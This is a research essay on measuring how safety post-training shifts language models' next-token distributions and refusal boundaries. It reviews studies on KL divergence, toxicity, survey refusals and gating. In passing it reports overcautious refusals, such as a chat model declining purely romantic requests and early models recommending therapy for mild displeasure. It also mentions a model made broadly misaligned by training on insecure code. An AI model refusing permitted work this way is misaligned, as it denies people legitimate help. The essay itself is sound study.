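A high curve is weaker evidence of deep safety than it may seem, because KL divergence alone can't distinguish changes that matter for safety from changes in style. The training teaches a fixed routine for harmful prompts. A model that writes a formal risk assessment where its predecessor wrote something looser will differ from it in hundreds of places, and only some of those differences matter for safety. Lin and colleagues' stylistic tokens raise the same difficulty on ordinary questions.

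*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this more clearly because its response format marks where the model decides. Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B first write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision (comply or refuse), and then the reply. A system prompt sets up this format. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for the correct decision in one version, and for a reply that a judge model rates as safe in another.

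The prompted model's predictions before and after reinforcement learning diverge throughout the assessment, with a peak near the decision, and the divergence fades during the reply. Both sets of predictions already differ greatly at the first token from those of the same released model without the prompt, and this difference persists throughout. The early part of this second difference is weak evidence about safety, because the prompted model is instructed to begin with an assessment, while the unprompted model begins to answer.

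Ma and colleagues also forced the decision to "refuse", which made every reply safe, even before reinforcement learning. In a separate run, they applied the training signal only to tokens up to the decision. Safety still improved, but over-refusal also rose somewhat. Training can therefore change a reply completely without acting directly on its tokens, because the reply depends on the text before it. The word "refuse" in the decision line has the same effect as "I cannot" in Llama-2 Chat, but it comes later in the response.

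### A law or a recipe

The two models' predictions tend to diverge most where the text commits the model to answering or declining. Chat models of the Llama-2 generation commit in their first words, so Qi and colleagues found the peak there. In Ma and colleagues' format, the commitment follows an assessment, so the peak comes later. Training on answers that switch to refusal partway through, or on long safety reasoning, also raises the divergence later in the answer. The early peak is in this sense a product of training that teaches a model to refuse at once, and nothing in these results suggests that the first five or ten positions are special in themselves.

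The case is incomplete because the 2026 experiments all start from models that had already been through post-training. They measure what one more round of safety training (or one more instruction) changes, which is less than the full change from a pretrained base model. Compared with a base model, all of these systems would probably still differ greatly in their first-token predictions, if only because assistant replies and documents begin differently. That part of the difference isn't specific to sensitive content, and is as visible after a question about dogs as after a request for a weapon.

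The probability that the first token begins a refusal is a reasonable measure of refusal for a model that refuses in its opening words. But a model that reasons first may open with the same words whether it goes on to answer or refuse, and a first-token measurement would then miss the decision.

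## Text and prompts graded from mild to explicit

Qi and colleagues measured how divergence changes along an answer, but they used only overt requests, so their curve doesn't show how divergence differs between mild and explicit prompts. Measuring that would require varying the prompt while holding the token position fixed, for instance at the first token.

As prompts become more explicit, the divergence might rise steadily if the base model answers every version of a request in much the same way while the aligned model becomes increasingly likely to refuse. It might stay flat if post-training changes the style of replies equally on all subjects, or makes the model cautious about even mildly sensitive prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early case of such caution, in which many intermediate models gave the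 same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Or the divergence might peak near the refusal boundary, where the aligned model already refuses most of the time and the base model still answers. On overt requests the base model may refuse too, which narrows the gap.

A direct test must compare a base model's next-token distributions with those of the aligned model trained from it, using prompts at three or more levels of explicitness. With only two levels, a study can show a rise or a fall but not a peak. An incomplete search of the literature up to October 2026 found several studies that meet some of these conditions but none that meets them all, though one may exist.

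### One model pair, two levels of explicitness

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has the closest design. It compares Llama 3 70B with its Instruct version on racial stereotypes. In an implicit prompt, the model has to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In the matching explicit prompt, it has to state how far it agrees that black is related to one and white to the other. The 9,232 prompts also cover guilt and negative traits, and the two prompts in each pair are similar in length, word order and phrasing. Both models answered by greedy decoding.

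| Prompt | Biased answers, base | Biased answers, aligned | An unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.13% | about 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

Post-training nearly removed the stereotype from the explicit answers and strengthened it in the implicit ones. The change is larger on explicit prompts (41 percentage points against 27). If we treat each percentage as the probability of one of two answers, KL(A‖B) is 0.40 nats for explicit prompts and 0.20 for implicit ones. This conversion is rough because greedy decoding doesn't show how probable each choice was. KL divergence also doesn't show the more interesting result, that the two changes go in opposite directions, because it is positive either way.

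The prompts differ in task as well as explicitness, since one requires a pairing and the other a rating. The base model's 49.6% on the explicit prompts may therefore reflect a partial bias toward the stereotypes, or roughly random answers to rating questions. Sun, Mao and colleagues also tested variants that kept the pairing task. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names that suggest a race, the aligned model's biased answers fell from 91.4% to 38.5%. When they added a prefix about colour instead, the figure was almost unchanged at 93.6%. So the aligned model's answers depend on how openly race is mentioned, even when the task stays the same.

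Sun, Mao and colleagues looked for the reason inside the smaller Llama 3 8B models. They copied the internal state for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. States from the base model raised the two answers about equally, with a slight lean towards race. States from the aligned model favoured colour, unless the prompt used names. They suggest that the aligned model doesn't treat an ambiguous prompt as being about race, so whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes stays inactive. If so, post-training can change a model's answers to mild prompts in ways that have little to do with how close they are to a refusal. But the experiment has only two levels of explicitness and measures only ratings and pairings, so it can't locate a refusal boundary or show a peak there.

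### Four levels without a base model

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) used more levels of explicitness but tested only chat models. Lai gave four commercial systems 20 requests for sexual or romantic role-play, five at each of four levels, from a romantic evening to graphic description. Lai scored each response from 0 (complete refusal) to 4 (explicit or strongly implied sexual activity).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, including the purely romantic ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered at levels 1 and 2, gave mixed responses at level 3 and refused everything at level 4. GPT-4o wrote detailed romantic scenes at level 1 but refused at least one request at level 2. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and some of its replies contained a promise to keep things respectful followed by sexual content.

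If divergence from the base model peaks at the refusal boundary, the peak should fall at a different level for each model. For Gemini it would be around level 3. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it would be below the lowest level on the scale, so testing only this model on these prompts would show no peak. Averaging divergence across models at each level could flatten a peak that each of them has.

Lai used only five prompts per level, and some of the scores are uncertain. Lai describes DeepSeek's response to one level 3 prompt as explicit engagement but scores it 1, meaning a polite refusal. Lai cites another level 3 response both as an example of outright refusal and as an example of sexual content behind a show of restraint. The prompts aren't fully matched either, since the level 4 example lacks the role-play instruction that opens the examples for the other levels. These problems matter less for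 the broad pattern, which is too large to come from a point or two of scoring error.

### The same results on three scales

Other studies compare how often base and aligned models produce toxic text after milder and harsher prompts. They don't measure next-token distributions, but they show how much the shape of the curve of toxic output against prompt severity depends on the scale used to grade the prompts.

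In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used sentence beginnings taken from web text in the RealToxicityPrompts collection. They drew 1,000 at random and another 1,000 with high scores for severe toxicity. Each model continued every prompt by greedy decoding for up to 50 tokens, and a hate-speech classifier evaluated the continuations. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) used toxic and non-toxic prompts from another test set and scored the outputs with Google's Perspective API. The table's last column gives the factor by which post-training divided the odds of a toxic output, where odds are p / (1 − p) and p is the probability of a toxic output.

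| Study and model pair | Prompts | Toxic outputs, base → aligned | Fall in points | Relative fall | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | random | 2.1% → 1.0% | 1.1 | 52% | 2.1 |
| | severe | 14.0% → 7.2% | 6.8 | 49% | 2.1 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | random | 1.5% → 0.2% | 1.3 | 87% | 7.6 |
| | severe | 10.4% → 1.1% | 9.3 | 89% | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | non-toxic | 20.3% → 2.6% | 17.8 | 87% | 9.6 |
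| | toxic | 98.8% → 62.8% | 36.0 | 36% | 47 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mistral 7B | non-toxic | 21.7% → 4.7% | 17.0 | 78% | 5.6 |
| | toxic | 99.5% → 79.3% | 20.2 | 20% | 52 |

In percentage points, post-training has a larger effect on the harsher prompts in every pair. In relative terms, the effect is about the same at both levels in the data from Hawkins and colleagues, and much smaller on harsher prompts in the data from Zhang and colleagues. Measured in odds, which have no ceiling at 100%, the effect is again larger on harsher prompts, except for the Llama pair in the earlier study, where it is about the same at both levels. Any claim that post-training changes mild or explicit content more should therefore specify the scale.

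The toxicity levels aren't comparable across studies, partly because the prompts and classifiers differ. The base model Llama 3.1 8B gave toxic continuations to 14% of the severe prompts in one study, while Zhang and colleagues report 98.8% for it on toxic prompts. They describe their percentages as average toxicity scores, but the average can't be 98.8% when the expected maximum score for the same model is 0.84. The percentages may instead be the share of prompts with at least one toxic output in several attempts, which rises towards 100% with more attempts. The smallest percentages also need caution because they rest on very few outputs, such as two out of 1,000 for Gemma's 0.2% on random prompts.

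### The likelihood of implicit and explicit toxic text

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) adds probabilities to the comparison by giving fixed texts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and its Instruct version. The paper is mainly about a third model, which further training on insecure code had made harmful on unrelated questions too. For the likelihood comparison, Giordani took 400 prompts with answers from each of nine datasets and averaged the log-probabilities of the whole answers. The table orders the datasets by the base model's average, and its last two columns show how far the Instruct model's average is below the base model's.

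| Dataset | Content of the answers | Base | Instruct | Fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful QA | short factual answers | −43.1 | −77.5 | 34.4 | 80.0% |
| Insecure Code | code with security flaws | −49.7 | −105.4 | 55.6 | 111.9% |
| Code Alpaca | ordinary code | −57.8 | −91.1 | 33.3 | 57.5% |
| Alpaca | everyday instructions | −95.3 | −123.9 | 28.6 | 30.1% |
| Implicit Toxic | politely worded prejudice | −115.2 | −187.1 | 71.9 | 62.4% |
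| Alpaca Reward | everyday questions | −137.3 | −183.9 | 46.6 | 34.0% |
| Toxic | help with crimes and bullying | −171.2 | −235.3 | 64.2 | 37.4% |
| Anthropic HHRF | mixed replies to harmful questions | −403.9 | −556.6 | 152.6 | 37.7% |
| Toxic QA | eager help with extreme requests | −626.8 | −711.7 | 84.9 | 13.5% |

The Instruct model gives every dataset a lower probability than the base model does. Among the three sets with "toxic" in their names, the relative drop is 62.4% for the implicit text, 37.4% for the toxic text and 13.5% for the toxic question-answer pairs. This ordering fits a peak in the relative drop near the refusal boundary, if one reads the implicit set as borderline and the other two as overt. The benign sets Alpaca and Alpaca Reward add a little support, because their base averages are close to that of the implicit text but their relative drops are only about half as large.

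In absolute terms the order changes, and Toxic QA has the largest fall of the three. Whether the absolute or the relative fall is more reliable depends on where in the answers the change occurs. Answer length would cancel out of the percentage if post-training increased every token's negative log-probability by the same proportion, but the divergence is usually concentrated in the opening. Suppose post-training lowers the log-probability of every answer's opening by 50 log units and leaves the rest unchanged. An answer that started at −100 then falls by 50%, while a longer one that started at −600 falls by 8%. The ranking of the three toxic sets could therefore come from answer length alone, although length wouldn't explain why the implicit set falls more than benign sets with similar total log-probabilities.

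Style might explain that. The sample answers in the Toxic set begin with "Sure!" and continue with steps and numbered lists, and one in Toxic QA begins "Of course! Let's dive into". Chat assistants write this way, so post-training should make the style of these answers more probable even as it makes their content less probable. The samples of implicitly toxic text are casual first-person opinions about sexual orientation and body weight, which no assistant would volunteer in that tone. Their low probability under the Instruct model may therefore reflect their style as much as their prejudice. Llama-13B generated these replies to contexts written by people, according to *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025). *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced this kind of data, shows outputs from a version of that model trained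 to be implicitly toxic.

There is also a difference between what these figures measure and the divergence between the models. Let D be the distribution from which a dataset's answers come. The average fall is then

E[ ln B(y | x) − ln A(y | x) ] = KL(D‖A) − KL(D‖B)

with the average taken over the dataset. The fall compares how far each model is from the dataset's writers. It equals a divergence between the two models only when the base model itself wrote the answers, in which case KL(D‖B) is zero and the rest is KL(B‖A).

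Post-training concentrates a model on its own way of answering, so other answers become less likely, even harmless ones. This helps to explain the lower probabilities on benign text. In line with this narrowing, average next-token entropy fell by 35% to 49% on the benign sets, 38% on the implicit set, 23% on the toxic set and 13% on Toxic QA. Further training on insecure code raised the probability of the ordinary answers too, with the Alpaca figure rising from −123.9 to −81.9, above the base model's. That is hard to explain if the fall in probability on toxic text mainly measured safety.

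Giordani finds no significant difference between the aligned and misaligned datasets, which is a fair reading of averages published without any measure of spread. The implicit set is a mild exception worth following up. Giordani used refusals to the Toxic set's requests in another experiment and could have used them as a control here. Scoring both the refusal and the harmful answer to each request would have shown how much probability moved from one to the other.

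### An example with two outcomes

We can examine the peak hypothesis without a network by reducing a model's reply to two outcomes, refuse or comply. This simplification is severe, but it captures much of what happens at the first token. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared one model's first-token distributions on harmful and benign prompts and found a large KL divergence between them, because replies to harmful prompts usually started with "Sorry" and replies to benign ones did not.

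If the aligned model refuses with probability a and the base model with probability b,

KL(A‖B) = a · ln(a / b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

Let the aligned model refuse 3% of the time on a mild prompt, 80% on a borderline one and 99% on an overt one. Pair it first with a base model whose refusals rise from 2% to 10% to 50%, and then with a base model that refuses 1% of the time whatever the prompt. (The rates are invented.)

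| | Mild | Borderline | Overt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model refuses | 3% | 80% | 99% |
| **Base model refuses** | **2%** | **10%** | **50%** |
| KL(A‖B) | 0.002 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| KL(B‖A) | 0.002 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| **Base model refuses** | **1%** | **1%** | **1%** |
| KL(A‖B) | 0.013 | 3.19 | 4.50 |
| KL(B‖A) | 0.009 | 1.54 | 4.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.003 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

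KL(A‖B) peaks at the boundary when the base model's refusals rise as prompts become more explicit, but it keeps rising through the overt prompt when the base model hardly refuses. The aligned model is the same in both cases, so the peak occurs because the base model's refusal rate gets closer to the aligned model's on overt prompts. With the borderline figures unchanged, KL(A‖B) peaks at the boundary only if the base model refuses the overt prompt more than about 24% of the time. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refuse 48% of harmful requests, which makes a peak at the boundary the more plausible pattern, at least for those models and prompts.

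Even then, whether there is a peak depends on the direction of KL. KL(B‖A) keeps rising in the first case, from 1.15 to 1.61, because the base model still puts half of its probability on complying with the overt prompt, while the aligned model puts almost none there. One study could therefore find a peak using KL(A‖B) and another a steady rise using KL(B‖A), and both could be right about the same pair of models.

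The real next-token distribution contains many ways of refusing and many more ways of answering. Sort the possible openings into refusals R and everything else C, and the full divergence splits into three parts:

KL(A‖B) = [refuse-or-comply part] + a · KL(A_R‖B_R) + (1 − a) · KL(A_C‖B_C)

A_R is the aligned model's distribution over refusals alone, rescaled to sum to 1, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The two-outcome figure is the part in brackets, so the full divergence is at least that large. The remaining terms measure differences in wording, and their weights change as refusals become more common.

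These weights can reverse the result. Suppose the two models differ by 3 nats in how they begin an answer and by 0.5 nats in how they begin a refusal, at every level. With the base model whose refusals rise, the full KL(A‖B) is 2.93 on the mild prompt, 2.36 on the borderline one and 1.16 on the overt one. The total falls steadily, even though the refuse-or-comply part still peaks in the middle. Aligned models open even harmless replies with unusually sharp distributions, so this case may be realistic.

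Average refusal rates can also mislead. An aligned model that refuses about 80% of the time on a group of borderline prompts may refuse each prompt 80% of the time, or it may refuse four-fifths of the prompts 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. If the base model refuses every prompt 10% of the time, the average KL(A‖B) is 1.36 in the first case and 1.79 in the second. Researchers therefore have to compute the divergence for each prompt before averaging.

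Newer models may also have a less distinct boundary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that aims for safe and useful answers instead of a choice between full compliance and refusal. This training makes failures less severe on dual-use prompts, whose answers could serve good or bad ends. A model trained this way may begin a borderline reply much like an ordinary answer and leave out the dangerous detail later. The first-token divergence could then be unremarkable at the boundary even though the rest of the answer differs a good deal.

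### An experiment that would separate the curves

The prompts would come in series of perhaps seven, each about one subject and rising from mild to explicit. Prompts within a series should have the same length and grammatical form. The paired prompts in *Safety for Whom?* are a good model because both prompts in a pair keep the same named event or institution. That study also compared refusal rates across four ranges of prompt length and included harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry or "attack" in the analysis of an election campaign. A parallel series of such harmless prompts would show how much of the divergence follows the vocabulary alone.

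Grading the series is hard because existing scales mix explicitness with other properties. *BingoGuard* (2025) has four written levels for sexual content, starting with educational material. Its highest level covers both graphic description and the promotion of commercial sex or sexual enslavement, so a text can reach it by being more explicit or more harmful. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* calls a text mildly toxic if its toxicity probability is between 0.5 and 0.6, and highly toxic above 0.75. A middling probability may mean mild text, or harsh text on which the raters or the classifier disagreed. *ImpScore* (2024) provides a learned score for how implicit a sentence is, which is closer to a measure of explicitness. But in one of its test sets, a band at the implicit end consists largely of near-copies of one sentence, so an average over that band mostly reflects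 that sentence. Collecting separate human ratings of explicitness and harm before anyone runs the models would be slower but would give clearer grades.

Each prompt then needs two kinds of measurement from both models. The first is the refusal rate, measured on complete answers. Larsen ran each prompt 20 times, but five runs used greedy decoding and should be nearly identical, and the other fifteen mixed three temperatures. Estimating the probability of refusal under a single distribution requires independent samples at one temperature, preferably 1, and many more of them from the base model. If a base model refuses 1% of the time, 20 samples will contain no refusals about 82% of the time, and the estimated KL(A‖B) will then be infinite if the aligned model ever refuses. A judge should also label refusal and harm separately, as Wang and colleagues did for Olmo 3, because a base model may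 ramble without refusing or answering the request.

The other measurement is the divergence itself, computed as KL in both directions and as Jensen-Shannon divergence, at the first token and along answers written by each model. Harmless series with the same wording would show how much of the divergence is unrelated to sensitive content. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examined positions where two models disagreed most, relative to their entropy, and the examples included formatting differences: single versus double dollar signs around mathematics, and a heading where the other model used bold type. Running the base model both with the chat template and in a plain "User" and "Assistant" format would show how much the result depends on the prompt format.

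Refusal rates, measured on samples set aside for that purpose, should determine which prompt in each series is the boundary prompt. The test is then whether its divergence is higher than that of both the mildest and the most explicit prompt. Checking only whether the highest divergence falls between the two ends would be a poor test, because that would happen five times in seven if all seven prompts had the same true divergence and differed only by noise. If divergence rises with explicitness, it would be highest at the most explicit prompt. If it is flat, the differences between levels would be no larger than in the harmless series.

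Comparing several aligned models trained from one base model would make the test stronger. If their boundaries fall at different levels of explicitness, as those of Lai's chat models did, a real boundary peak should move with them while the base model and the prompts stay the same. One could also subtract the part of the difference that comes from refusing or complying, which can be calculated from the two refusal rates. If the peak then disappears, it came from how the two refusal rates change with explicitness. If some of it remains, the models also differ more in their wording near the boundary.

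## Survey questions in three tiers of sensitivity

Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, come fairly close to the experiment just described, because they use three levels of sensitivity and test base models alongside the aligned models trained from them. But they mostly count refusals, and their levels grade only the subject of a question, while the wording stays polite. They take the questions from two opinion surveys, the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, and compare each model's answers with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The first version, from October 2025, tested seven aligned models. The current version, *The Alignment Veto*, has four authors and covers 26 models, including three base models and several checkpoints from training stages between the base and aligned models.

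### Tiers, personas and scores

| Tier | Questions | Example | Expected behaviour of aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 47 | How important is family in your life? | No refusal |
| Mildly sensitive | 788 | Political opinions, such as whether citizens must support government decisions they disagree with | Some hedging, no reliable refusal |
| Highly sensitive | 29 | How much do you trust people of another religion? | Frequent refusal or deflection |

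The tiers are partly circular because the annotators' rubric, paraphrased in the last column, classes a question as highly sensitive if aligned models often refuse it. A higher refusal rate in that tier is therefore to be expected. The annotators also had trouble with the lower boundary. When three of them relabelled a sample of 100 questions, they didn't all agree that any of the five originally labelled neutral was neutral. The sample contained only three highly sensitive questions, so it is a weak check on the upper boundary.

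In the persona framing, the prompt starts with "Imagine you are an average Egyptian" (or another nationality) and then asks the question. The third-person framing asks how an average Egyptian would respond. An automated judge then labels each response as a refusal or not. In a check of 500 responses it had labelled as refusals, 136 contained an answer. Some of the real refusals have little to do with the subject of the question. When Aya Expanse 8B was asked to answer as an average Iraqi about having homosexual neighbours, it replied that an AI has no personal experiences and so can't be an average Iraqi. It also declined to rate the importance of politics in its life when the prompt gave it no persona.

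For the responses that count as answers, the study computes a normalized value alignment score (NVAS):

NVAS = average over questions of [ 1 − |v − h| / (max − min) ]

Here v is the model's answer, h is the survey result for that country (usually the mean answer), and max and min are the ends of the scale. For example, when asked to rate how justifiable violence against other people is on a scale from 1 to 10, Moroccans gave a mean answer of 2.8. Gemma 3 27B answered 3, which scores 1 − 0.2/9 = 0.98. An answer of 10 would have scored 0.20.

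Even a model that picked its numbers uniformly at random would have an expected NVAS of at least 0.5 on every question, because its average error would be at most half the scale, whatever people in the country think.

### Olmo 3 32B from base to instruct

Zahraei and Asgari test Olmo 3 32B as a base model, after SFT, after DPO, and as the final instruct version. On the highly sensitive questions, the base model has a refusal rate of 20.5%, and its accepted answers have an NVAS of 0.477. The refusal rate falls after SFT, although the caption to these results describes a rise.

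Both of the base model's figures fit poorly with the idea that post-training suppresses knowledge the base model had. Its refusal rate is already close to the average for the study's instruct models, which is about 24% when the seven topics are weighted by number of questions. Its accuracy is slightly below what random answers would score. The persona prompt doesn't bring out whatever this base model knows about opinion in Jordan or Tunisia.

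A base model's "refusal" may simply be a failure to follow the format, because a base model doesn't always reply to a bare question. The study's results suggest this, since several base and SFT checkpoints often failed to answer highly sensitive questions but did not show the gap between sensitive and neutral questions that marks a safety effect.

This could also explain why the refusal rate falls with SFT. As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model never refuses but fails to give a usable answer 20% of the time because of formatting. After SFT, formatting failures drop to 2% and refusals rise to 13%. If both are counted as refusals, the measured rate falls from 20% to 15% even though the model has learned to refuse. The combined rate alone can't separate the two changes.

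The study includes one comparison of next-token probabilities across the same four checkpoints. It computes the cosine similarity between the model's distributions over the answer options under the persona and third-person framings. The similarity is 1 when the two distributions are the same.

| Checkpoint | 32B, all questions | 32B, highly sensitive | 7B, all questions | 7B, highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
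| Base | 0.816 | 0.949 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| After SFT | 0.863 | 0.746 | 0.877 | 0.826 |
| After DPO | 0.856 | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| Final instruct | 0.799 | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.856 |

In the 32B model, SFT makes the two framings produce much less similar distributions on highly sensitive questions, while the similarity over all questions rises slightly. DPO and the final stage barely change the similarity on highly sensitive questions. In the 7B model, the drop after SFT is about half as large, and later stages partly reverse it.

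Zahraei and Asgari instead suggest that DPO introduces the suppression. They studied the Tulu 3 models, which have a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers and compared the predicted answer numbers for highly and mildly sensitive questions. The gap was largest in the DPO checkpoint. But the two tiers contain different questions with different typical answers, so some gap would be normal. Different model families may also learn to refuse at different stages.

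The base model's high similarity score doesn't prove that it knew more, either, because two nearly flat distributions are also very similar. A model that ignored both the framing and the country would score close to 1, which would fit the base model's poor accuracy.

### Refusal rates across 26 models

The refusal rate is higher on highly sensitive questions than on mildly sensitive ones in 15 of the 26 models. This majority is weak, since 26 fair coin tosses give at least 15 heads about 28% of the time. The models are also less independent than coin tosses, because half of them descend from three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B). The 26 include those three base models, which should instead serve as the comparison for post-training. A better measure would be the number of pairs of base and aligned models in which the gap between tiers grew.

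Refusal rates vary more within the highly sensitive tier than this count shows. Across the instruct models, the average refusal rate is 42% for questions about LGBTQ+ people and 7% for those about racial and ethnic tolerance. Nearly every instruction-tuned model produces refusals when asked to rate, on a ten-point scale, how justifiable violence, terrorism or homosexuality is. An average over the tier mixes questions near the refusal boundary with others that the same models nearly always answer.

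Zahraei and Asgari define a "safety tax" as how much more often a model refuses highly sensitive questions than neutral ones. Across 17 models, it correlates only weakly with model size (0.169), but with so few models the data are compatible with anything from a modest negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one (roughly −0.34 to 0.60). Post-training doesn't have to produce these extra refusals. GPT-5 has a safety tax of −0.029, so it refuses sensitive questions slightly less often than neutral ones, and its answers to the sensitive questions score 0.756 in the third-person framing.

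### Gating or erasure

An aligned model that declines to report a country's views may still be able to predict them. Post-training could leave the information in the network but block its expression in some contexts (*gating*), or it could remove or overwrite the information so that a different prompt can't recover it (*erasure*). Zahraei and Asgari argue mainly for gating.

Part of the study's case is that changing a question's framing can produce accurate answers where the model had refused. When told to answer as an average Jordanian whether university is more important for a boy than for a girl, the DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B refused. When asked how an average Jordanian would respond, it answered 3, matching the survey mean of 3.0. The study lists 15 such cases, all with an NVAS of at least 0.97. They show that a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge, but because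 the list includes only successes, it doesn't show how often answers to reframed questions are wrong. A random guess on the four-point scale would match the Jordanian mean a quarter of the time.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found something similar in a setting that didn't involve refusals, in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. Naming the cultural context in the prompt made answers much better adapted to it, which suggests that models have cultural knowledge they don't use by default. This makes gating more plausible, but it doesn't show that post-training causes it.

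The statistical evidence comes from a score that Zahraei and Asgari can compute even when the model refuses. They take the model's first-token probabilities for the answer numbers, rescale them to sum to 1, and score the average number as they would a written answer. On the 29 highly sensitive questions, refused responses score 0.025 higher than accepted responses to the same questions (p = 0.025). This is the result we would expect from gating if the model withholds answers it could have given accurately.

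The effect is small and depends on the questions. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the average difference disappears (−0.000, p = 0.994), and Zahraei and Asgari accept that the finding is specific to certain topics. Measures that use the whole distribution support the hypothesis more. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the refused distributions were closer to the human ones in 15 of 19 comparisons on the wider set, but in only 11 of 17 on the original 29 questions.

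The scores are also sensitive to layout. In the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B, reversing the labels of the answer options raised the average score by 0.070, almost three times the 0.025 effect in question. Some of that shift would cancel when comparing refused and accepted responses with the same labels, but it is a reason not to rely on a difference that small.

Comparing the framings gives stronger evidence. On the highly sensitive questions, refused distributions are closer to the human data than accepted ones in the persona framing, but accepted distributions are closer in the third-person framing. Neither of the other tiers shows this reversal. Zahraei and Asgari had predicted it because they expected the third-person framing to move accurate answers into the accepted responses and leave inaccurate ones among the refusals. The result fits gating well, but it could also arise if the framing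 changes which models refuse and which questions they refuse, since both changes alter the mix of responses being compared.

The same problem affects accuracy on accepted answers, because those answers are a selected sample. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on the easy half of a question set and 0.5 on the difficult half, for an average of 0.70. If post-training makes it refuse half of the difficult questions, its average rises to 0.77 without any gain in knowledge. Refusing easy questions would instead lower the average without any loss of knowledge. The study partly addresses this by tracking only the questions that Olmo 3 7B answered at all four checkpoints. This keeps the question set fixed but excludes the questions that post-training made the model refuse.

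The division between gated topics and badly represented ones is also less clear than the study describes. The average NVAS is 0.58 for both LGBTQ+ and gender-equality questions, not far above the random floor. Yet the study describes the models' answers as reasonably accurate on LGBTQ+ questions, which would make the many refusals there a case of gating, and as bad on gender-equality questions.

The models' internal activations give some evidence for both gating and erasure. In Tulu 3 8B, Zahraei and Asgari switched off individual features of the activations and found one at layer 17 that acts as a gate. But in seven aligned models, simple predictors trained on the activations recovered differences between countries from early layers but not from late ones, which looks more like erasure. They conclude that both probably occur, with gating dominant on highly sensitive questions. They did not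 run these predictors on base models, so the failure in late layers may predate post-training.

### Separating the two with next-token probabilities

A direct test would give the same question to a base model and its aligned version and split each next-token distribution into two parts: the answer options O, and every other token N. The divergence between the models then splits as it did for refusing and complying:

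KL(A‖B) = [answer-or-not part] + a · KL(A_O‖B_O) + (1 − a) · KL(A_N‖B_N)

Here a is the total probability the aligned model gives to the answer options, and A_O and B_O are the two models' distributions over the options alone, rescaled to sum to 1. Pure gating would change the part in brackets and leave KL(A_O‖B_O) at zero. Erasure would also change the relative probabilities of the options.

The total divergence, KL(A‖B), hardly distinguishes a model that only chooses the survey options less often from one whose preferences among them have also changed. Suppose the base model B puts 0.80 of its probability on four options, split 40/30/20/10, and the aligned model A puts only 0.10 there. If the split stays the same and so do the relative probabilities within N, the set of all other responses, the total is 1.15 nats. If post-training also flattens the split to 25% each, the total is 1.16.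 The divergence among the options, KL(A_O‖B_O), is then 0.12 nats, but it adds only a tenth of that to the total because the aligned model chooses an option only a tenth of the time. Researchers therefore have to report KL(A_O‖B_O) separately. They also have to compare both models' distributions over the options with the survey results, since a change in the split could be an improvement.

This test would avoid the selection problem by including the refused questions. It would also help with the base model's formatting failures. If the base model puts little probability on the options even after a few worked examples, it isn't doing the task, and the relative probabilities of the options mean little.

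The same caution applies to aligned models. When Aya Expanse 8B declined to rate the importance of politics, its rescaled probability for "very important" was 0.992, which Zahraei and Asgari read as a strong hidden preference. But if all the options together had a probability of 0.001 before rescaling, the model would have given that answer less than one time in a thousand, and the preference could be little more than a tendency to start with the digit 1. The total before rescaling would show how close the model was to answering at all.

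Measuring the probability of refusal would also show changes that counting refusals misses, such as a rise from 5% to 45% that leaves the most likely response unchanged. *Refusal tokens* describes a method for adjusting this probability. Training adds a special token to the start of refusals, and raising or lowering that token's probability afterwards changes how often the model refuses. This requires no further training, so two versions of the model with identical weights could have very different refusal counts.

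## Political and harmful prompts at graded levels of intensity

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) keeps the subject of a question fixed and makes the wording more hostile, whereas the survey tiers changed the subject and kept the wording polite. The study covers eight topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang. Each topic has one prompt at each of four levels (neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative), for a total of 32. Each of these prompts has a counterpart with the same structure about events elsewhere. For Tiananmen, the counterpart is Kent State, where American soldiers shot students in 1970.

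In the series below, the neutral question about Tiananmen is Frank's, and the rest are invented illustrations.

| Level | Tiananmen | Kent State |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What happened at Tiananmen Square? | What happened at Kent State? |
| Pointed | Why did soldiers fire on protesters in Beijing in 1989? | Why did soldiers fire on protesters in Ohio in 1970? |
| Accusatory | How does the Chinese government excuse its killing of protesters in 1989? | How does the American government excuse its killing of protesters in 1970? |
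| Provocative | China's rulers murdered their own students. Why would anyone call them legitimate? | America's rulers murdered their own students. Why would anyone call them legitimate? |

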